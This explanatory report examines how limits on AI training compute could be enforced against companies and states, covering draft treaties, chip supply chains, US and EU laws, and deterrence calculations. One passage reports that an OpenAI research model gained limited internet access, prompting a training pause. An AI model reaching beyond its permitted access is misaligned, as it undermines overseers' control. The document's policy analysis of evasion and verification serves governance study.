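# State evasion of limits on AI development, and how such limits can be enforced

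## Limits on AI development and whom they bind

A limit on AI development is a rule that forbids, caps or licenses the building of AI systems beyond a certain size or ability. People propose such limits because a very capable system might upset the military balance between states, escape human control, or help someone build a biological weapon. The strictest proposals aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, until someone knows how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty for that purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that favours a halt.

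Any limit on AI development needs something to measure and someone to bind. Researchers largely agree on what to measure, but they agree much less on whom to bind.

### Why most proposals restrict compute

Most proposals would regulate compute, which means either the computation used to train or run an AI model or the chips that perform it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They settle for limiting the size of the training run because developers and inspectors can both measure it.

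Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate. The usual case for governing chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and rests on four properties. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to provide chips. Computing power is easy to count and report. Only a few companies can make the specialised chips.

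Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) name them in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of where enforcement would fail first. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that AI chips need. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds the processors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, with so few factories to watch, inspectors could follow every new chip and, in the worst case, governments could stop production.

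Power use can also reveal a large cluster of AI chips. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI processor, draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, and a building that houses them needs a cooling plant that is unusual for its size.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a less reliable one as algorithms improve. The same amount of computing then yields a more capable model, so a threshold that covers every worrying system in one year may miss some a few years later. Scher and colleagues therefore set a low threshold and pair it with restrictions on research. Their ban starts slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold.

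### From operations to chips

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. FLOP, for floating-point operations, counts steps of arithmetic and measures how large a training run is. FLOP/s counts operations per second and measures how fast chips work. Because chips differ in speed, proposals usually convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, meaning that the chip uses 16 binary digits for each value.

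A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. It can be set in total operations or in operations per second, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses both. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. It also requires owners of any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents to keep it in a facility that the government has declared to the treaty's inspectors.

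The choice of 16 makes sense because a forbidden run on that many unmonitored chips would take years. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak speed of 16 × 990 = 15,840 trillion FLOP/s. Real training never reaches the peak, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If 40% of the peak goes into useful work, the cluster performs about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes roughly 158 million seconds, or five years. Ten thousand H100s under the same assumption need about three days.

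The table below repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes, still at 40% utilisation, and assumes each chip draws about one kilowatt. The last column uses 10^27 FLOP, the threshold for a ban in two more permissive proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| H100s | Power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
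| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 10 months |

A forbidden run is still possible under the cap on unmonitored clusters, but it would be so slow that a violator would probably give up, or would need more chips and so become easier to find.

The time needed depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues get two years, where the calculation above gives five, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. They call those settings "realistic but optimistic". If better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, sixteen chips could get there in six months at the slower rate. Even without better algorithms, a hundred such clusters working together would finish in under three weeks, which is why the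 draft treats chips that share a fast connection, or that work jointly on one task, as a single cluster.

### Three kinds of limit

The most familiar kind of limit is a national law that binds companies. A legislature sets the rule, a regulator checks compliance, and a court can fine the offender or shut it down. The AI laws of the European Union and several American states work this way. The state has authority over the company, which has no say in whether the rule applies to it.

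Export controls, by contrast, let one state use its power over suppliers to hold back another state's industry. American controls on AI chips for China are the main example. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened them again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that few Chinese orders had come in while China built up its own chip industry. Because the target of an export control has not agreed to it, the Chinese government would break no commitment by ignoring smugglers who ship forbidden chips to China, though the smugglers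 themselves break American law.

An agreement between states does create such commitments. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to conduct training runs above the threshold and not to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. The first promise covers the government's own conduct, while the second requires it to police everyone else by passing and applying national law. The United States has passed laws of this kind for earlier treaties. After it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act in 1998 to bring American companies into line with it, and after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, Congress amended the Clean Air Act.

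Defection means openly or secretly breaking an accepted limit while others keep to it. A state that has promised both to obey a limit and to enforce it on companies can defect without training anything itself, by not enforcing the limit on a favoured company.

Fear of defection makes such agreements hard to reach. A state that stops while its rival carries on in secret may end up worse off than if neither had signed. Each side therefore wants verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to the rule) and enforcement (anything done to prevent, stop or punish a violation). A government usually supplies both within its own country, but no such authority exists between countries, so a state may catch another cheating and still have no good way to stop it.

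### Where the United States and China stand

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so no worldwide agreement can hold without both. In 2026 they talked about AI more than they had for years but did not agree on any limit on compute.

Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the US and Chinese governments last held an official AI dialogue in May 2024. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one.

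Their summit in Washington in late September made the plan more specific. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" here is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not the far more capable systems that the draft treaties are meant to prevent. The Chinese State Council's version, printed beside the American one in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has nearly the same wording but uses the term "AI".

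Neither commitment restrains anybody. Stan points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote at the time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), was warmer but no more specific. Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue, jointly prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), saw no major breakthrough, though it cited analysts who valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

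On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. Eight days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told the American broadcaster NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

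Bessent described a more definite result, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne published his remarks in full.

These reports are open to doubt. Both come from American officials speaking to television channels. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. This is compatible with what Trump and Bessent said, but the account mentions no guardrails and no agreement on military AI. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military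 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding would also be hard to verify from outside, because a foreign observer would see little evidence of whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's choice.

The Shenzhen meeting did not settle the dispute over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved issues. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December 2026, the two governments have no binding limit on compute, so there is nothing yet to verify. They have announced no compute threshold, no inspections and no exchange of data on chips.

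### What a government controls that a company does not

Suppose they did have one, and a company then trained a model above the threshold. A regulator could demand the company's records, question its engineers and go to court if it refused. Scher and colleagues count on such powers to find the chips inside each country. They list compulsory reporting of clusters, sales records from chip distributors, interviews with people who know how to build data centres, and police involvement where the authorities suspect concealment.

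If the government ordered the run itself, or found out about it and kept quiet, the run would be a state-backed programme. This term covers any AI effort that a government owns, directs or knowingly shields, including one inside a private company. The violator then holds the same enforcement powers that could be used against a company. The regulator answers to the ministers who approved the project, and prosecutors need not bring a case. An engineer who tells foreign inspectors about the run may be committing a crime under secrecy law, whereas the law might have protected an engineer who reported a company.

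The designers of these schemes know about the gap. Scher and colleagues write that gathering chips into declared sites "may not be sufficient" if a country deliberately undermines its own effort, and they propose intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections for further assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out each measure properly, and they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

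A state's ability to hide an AI programme does not depend on its type of government. The United States, its allies and China can all classify a project and prosecute those who disclose it. States are not necessarily likelier to cheat than companies, because being able to hide a programme does not give them a motive to have one, and a government caught cheating may lose more than a company would. But rules for companies work largely because a more powerful authority can enforce them. It is unclear how well the same rules would work on a state, which controls the police, the courts and the secrecy laws itself.

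## Enforcing a limit against a company

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union do not limit how much compute a company may use for training, but they give regulators many of the tools they would need to enforce such a limit. These include reports, audits, fines and, in Europe, the power to have a model taken off the market.

### Four laws that require disclosure

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 H100s about a month at 40% utilisation. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably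 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

New York and Illinois borrowed most of this wording. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day, but developers there have until 2028 to publish a framework. Illinois is also the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

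The EU's AI Act applies to much smaller models. The Commission defines a general-purpose model as one trained with over 10^23 FLOP that can generate language (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). It gained its enforcement powers over the makers of these models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines.

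The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above a certain amount of compute. Disclosure duties begin at a tenth of that amount in the EU and at a hundred times that amount in the three American states. None of these four laws limits how much compute a developer may use.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^23 FLOP, if they generate language |
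| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", for models with systemic risk |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Commission can evaluate models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
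| Cap on training compute | None | None | None | None |

All three American states require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Getting information from a company

Reporting takes the least work for the regulator, because the company collects the facts. It works on a private firm partly because a false report is itself a violation, and many employees may know it is false. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Reports under a compute cap would be easier to check than today's safety frameworks, since they would consist largely of chip counts, dates and numbers of operations.

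The current duties have gaps. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that this was deliberate, as amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The American laws also require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they provide fines only for large developers. A laboratory with wealthy backers and little revenue could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, conceal an incident and face no fine under these acts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally defined large developers by compute and switched to revenue in the final text.

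An audit lets an outsider check the company's account. Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and state officials, like the public, get only the redacted version.

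The company pays for the audit, so it costs the state little. But the company also chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again, and few people outside the laboratories understand frontier models well enough to do the work. Latham & Watkins (2026) calls the audit a significant new obligation, but the auditor mostly checks whether a developer has followed a framework that the developer wrote. A compute cap would give auditors something more definite to check, and they could do so by comparing training logs with chip purchases and electricity bills.

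A regulator who suspects the reports are false needs a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. A court can punish a company that ignores one. The three American acts do not create a subpoena power, so an attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or sue first and demand documents during the case.

The EU wrote a comparable power into the AI Act. *Article 101* (European Commission, 2026) sets the same maximum fine for refusing to provide documents, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model as for breaking the Act's main rules. The Commission can therefore punish obstruction without first proving what the company was hiding. Using this power mainly takes expert time, because a company can hand over huge numbers of documents and investigators need expertise to read records such as training logs.

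Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has left out of its records. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. Illinois has similar protections without the special rule on proof, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

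These protections cost the state almost nothing, but an employee who reports a violation still risks their career. They also cover fewer people than enforcing a compute cap would require. In California and Illinois, the special protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and California's legislators removed contractors from the bill. The engineers who schedule jobs on the cluster and the technicians who install the chips are the most likely to notice a forbidden training run, but they would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

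### Making a company stop

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer, 0.2% of a year's revenue. It would cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue 0.005%, whereas the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. California and New York both considered higher fines. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

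In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a different formula, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 1047's penalties as up to 10% of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a training run costing $300 million, the maximum fines would be $30 million and then $90 million. This formula suits a compute cap better than a fixed sum because the fine grows with the size of the forbidden run.

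Fines are slow as well. In the three American states, only the attorney general can sue for them. Before the European Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This procedure is reasonable protection for a company accused by mistake, but a training run may finish long before the case does.

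Licences avoid some of this delay because the company needs permission before it starts. If it trains without a licence, the regulator does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. New York and Illinois have taken a small step towards licensing. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither law requires officials to judge whether the model is safe, so this is closer to registration than to licensing. A company that fails to file can be liable for $1,000 a day.

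A real licensing system, such as the approval the draft treaty requires for runs above 10^22 FLOP, would cost much more to operate. The regulator would need experts who could judge applications quickly, and harmless projects would have to wait for their decisions. Companies with friends in government might also get approval more easily.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could halt a training run before it finished. Courts can enforce injunctions against companies because a company's data centres, bank accounts and managers are usually within their jurisdiction. There is time for an urgent hearing during a run that lasts a month, but hardly during one that lasts three days. Judges also want good evidence before they order a company to leave expensive equipment idle, and a regulator may not have it that early.

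Under SB 53, employees who face retaliation can seek an injunction, but the remedy against a developer that breaks the law's safety rules is a civil penalty. The EU can go further under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, which allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. This power applies to models on the market and does not allow the Commission to stop a training run.

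A company can't serve an employee's prison sentence the way it can pay a fine. The three American acts provide only for civil penalties, however, and the EU's fines on model providers are administrative. Laws against fraud and obstruction may still apply to someone who lies to investigators, and the United States can already prosecute chip smugglers. Criminal cases take a lot of work to bring, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and usually have to show intent. Heavy criminal penalties might also make engineers more reluctant to report honest mistakes.

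### Exemptions for governments and their contractors

These tools work only if the law applies to the developer, and military work is largely exempt. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exemption covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is a better framework for defence.

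The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, since a system that also has civilian uses remains covered. But according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which is not, and a future court ruling might narrow the exemption.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* places research and development before release outside the Act. A government that secretly trained a model and never put it on the market could therefore avoid the Act without needing the military exemption.

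The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves a similar gap. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it binds states directly, but Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence". A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

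The American state laws exempt governments through their definitions. New York and Illinois define a "person", and so a developer, as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. All three states exclude the lawful activity of the federal government from catastrophic risk. New York also exempts the Empire AI consortium, which the state set up with universities to provide computing power for research. This exemption is probably harmless, given the consortium's academic purpose, but it shows how easily a legislature can leave out a programme that its own government supports.

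New York or Illinois could not bring federal laboratories under its law by rewriting the definition. Federal law outranks state law under the US Constitution, and the Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that states may not tax or control federal operations. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it ruled that Maryland could not punish a federal postal driver for lacking a state driving licence. By the same reasoning, Illinois could not make a federal laboratory file a disclosure statement before training a model unless Congress allowed it.

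Sovereign immunity is a separate obstacle. Within a country, it generally prevents anyone from suing the government without its consent, although many governments have consented to some kinds of suit. Between countries, it means that one country's courts usually will not judge another's official acts. A California court could fine a Chinese company that does business in California, but it could not fine the Chinese army for training a model, and a Chinese court could not fine the Pentagon for doing so either.

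A private firm can gain some of this protection by working for a government. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body, so a federal agency could free a contractor from a duty under that law by writing an incompatible term into the contract. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the White House has also issued an executive order to limit state AI laws more generally, through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding.

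A company that moves abroad can still be subject to limits in the places where it wants to keep its customers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out that the EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters are. The RAISE Act likewise covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. But enforcing a cap on training would depend more on where the chips are than on where the customers are. If a company trained a model in a country without a cap and used it only internally, the country it had left would have little power over it except through any staff and property that stayed behind.

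### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also punish a company for asking for limits. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows the department to exclude the company from its contracts.

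Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, with opposite results. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

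The government's argument has some merit. If a supplier can change how a model behaves after the military has come to depend on it, the supplier has some control over military operations. But any developer that maintains its models can do much the same, so the argument could apply to many companies that want conditions on how a government uses their products.

The dispute was about the use of a model rather than a compute cap, but it matters for enforcement because a government that wanted to break a cap in secret would probably need help from its AI companies. A company that refused could lose government business, and it could not count on the courts to protect it. However, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes extensive cooperation between the government and AI companies, including Anthropic, alongside the public conflict.

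### Voluntary pauses

Companies can also limit themselves. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development at the frontier, and nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed a statement asking for the tools to make that possible. Leicht and Singer describe the steps a slowdown would require. The companies would need to agree on what "slower" means, such as a limit on capabilities or a different division of compute between research and customers. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check compliance. The government would then have to remove legal barriers and bind any company that refused to take part.

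Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so it is one of the legal barriers to a coordinated slowdown. Some people argue that the president could use it to stop the companies from coordinating, and Trump has shown no interest in a slowdown. Leicht and Singer also warn that an agreement would remove little of the risk if even one major developer stayed out.

Two companies paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model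 by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its smaller-scale research continued.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the Anthropic delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of pause. The estimate comes from a model, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a small effect is plausible when other companies keep training and the pausing company continues part of its research.

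The usual objection to such pauses is that they do not bind rivals abroad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", though Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies find serious risks in their own models. The objection has some merit, because a company that pauses could lose several weeks of its lead even if the pause hardly slows the field. But voluntary pauses do not bind domestic rivals either, and a domestic law could at least do that. They are also easy to end, since the company that announces a pause decides when it is over.

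### How much a limit on companies would cover

There is a good case for starting with companies anyway, because they own most of the relevant hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. If the danger comes mainly from the largest training runs, and companies carry out nearly all of those, a cap on companies would deal with most of the present risk even if the harder problem of binding states remained unsolved. It would also create the reporting systems and trained inspectors that an international agreement would later need.

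The 80% figure probably leaves out secret government clusters, because the dataset relies largely on public information. A more serious problem is that the owner of the chips may not be the one who decides how they are used. A government that wanted a forbidden run could pay a company to do it under a classified contract, and the statistics would still count the chips as private.

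## Judging whether a state is likelier to cheat than a company

Both a government and a company could gain from secretly breaking a compute limit, and both could lose if they were caught. A simple calculation does not settle which is likelier to cheat, but it shows what the answer depends on.

### The deterrence calculation

Compared with obeying the limit, a cheater gains G if it is not detected and loses L if it is. If the probability of detection is p, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p) × G and the expected loss is p × L. The two are equal when p = G/(G + L), and at any higher probability of detection the expected loss exceeds the expected gain.

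In an example with invented figures, a company would gain 10 from a forbidden training run if it went undetected and lose 40 if a regulator caught it. Since 10/(10 + 40) is 20%, any detection probability above 20% deters the company. A state would gain 50, because the model might bring a military advantage, and lose only 10, because other states can do little to punish it. Its threshold is 50/60, or about 83%. Inspectors who catch half of all violators would therefore deter the company but not the state.

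Small fines alone do not deter companies either. If a company expects to make $100 million from a forbidden model and risks only a $1 million fine, the chance of detection must be above 99% to deter it, even if the regulator also takes away the gain. If the company can pay the fine and keep the model, it comes out $99 million ahead even when detection is certain. A company has more to fear from losing the model, its customers or its access to chips.

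The figures for the state can be challenged because they assume it has little to lose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both paused AI development and can pay for monitoring. In the main example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. A cheater could therefore gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, and the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. These payoffs are illustrative too, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control behind them.

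In Gan's model, the only penalty for cheating is that the rival restarts its own programme, which puts both countries in the race they wanted to avoid. This can deter a state that values the agreement. But a state that signed under pressure and never wanted the limit would lose almost nothing if the agreement collapsed, so its threshold would be close to 100%.

Deterrence also leaves a good deal of risk, because a state that cheated at the 32% threshold would succeed 68% of the time. A government that doubts its rival's judgement, or its own estimate of the rival's payoffs, would want a much higher chance of detection than the formula requires.

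### Why a state might be likelier to cheat

A state may have a security motive as well as a commercial one, which raises G. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, and in this scenario they might become easy to find within a decade. A government that feared this could want a forbidden model even if it expected no income from it. The security experts OpenAI interviewed did not feel able to predict how AI would affect the balance of power. A company that expected its next model to dominate the world economy would also have a large G.

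The strongest reason to worry about states is probably that they control their own inspectors and courts, which matters whatever the government's motives are. A government is unlikely to punish a run it ordered, so p falls to whatever foreign inspectors and intelligence services can achieve without its help. If an agreement relied entirely on each country to police itself, p might be close to zero.

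Secrecy law reduces p further by making staff afraid to talk, and a state can also screen recruits and restrict their travel. But many AI researchers might refuse to work under such tight security.

Armed forces have guarded land that outsiders cannot enter, and some bases have their own power supply. A data centre on a base would attract fewer questions from neighbours and planning officials. The state would still have to obtain the chips, however, and they would give off as much heat as they do anywhere else. The greater advantage may be that a government can honestly refuse inspections of a base on the grounds that they can expose unrelated military secrets, without giving other states much reason to suspect it of cheating.

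States face weaker outside punishment than companies do, since other governments have to rely on means such as sanctions or sabotage. A state can also usually withdraw from an arms control treaty after giving notice (three months under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), while a company can't withdraw from a law and stay in the country. A state could therefore prepare in secret, leave lawfully and finish in the open. But withdrawing would warn rivals, which a state that wanted a head start would rather avoid. If a state had only changed its mind about the treaty, the right to leave may make it less likely to cheat.

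### Why a state might be less likely to cheat

Companies have most of the best chips and most of the people who know how to use them. A government that wanted a secret frontier model would have to take chips from a company, buy its own, or bring the company into the plan. All of these involve many people and leave records. This is a good reason not to expect a purely governmental programme, but only a weak reason not to expect one inside a company.

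Large secret programmes also leak. If each person independently has only a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving a programme away, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 63% with 1,000 people and about 18% with 200. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a small programme is much easier to hide. A leak may reach only a rival's spies, as happened with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. That might be enough for the rival to respond, but not to convince anyone else.

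States fear retaliation, which raises L, the loss from detection. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. L could therefore be tiny or enormous, depending on when detection comes and what the rival believes. A state would have less to fear if it expected others to notice late and argue for months.

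Restarting a paused programme is a milder and more credible form of retaliation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging agreements by how much the first side to defect improves its odds of winning the race. Either side can quickly leave an agreement that relies on monitoring. This may make the agreement look fragile, but it also reduces the first defector's head start, because the other side can leave just as quickly once it detects a violation.

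These arguments suggest that a state that has decided to cheat is harder to catch and punish than a company, but not that a state is likelier to cheat, as is usually claimed. Whether a state is likelier to decide to cheat depends on G and L, which vary between governments and which nobody has measured for either states or companies.

### "The Manhattan Trap" and the best reply to it

A state that believes its own superintelligence might destroy it has less reason to cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops this into an argument against racing. The paper responds to calls for the United States to build superintelligence before China. A commission that advises the US Congress had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme that year.

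Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that the case for racing depends on, and argue that a race is extremely dangerous if both are true. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that states are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what is at stake.

If such an advantage is possible, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. AI would probably have to improve very fast to give one country such a lead, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even under control, the system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own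 country, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from dictatorship might become a dictatorship itself.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and builds only because it expects the other to build. A prisoner's dilemma is different, because there each side does better by building whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs for one state:

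| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State builds | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite poor verification could be enough. But this result depends on the large gap between the value of mutual restraint (10) and that of building alone (2). If those values were 3 and 2.5, the state would need to be at least 67% confident that its rival would hold back.

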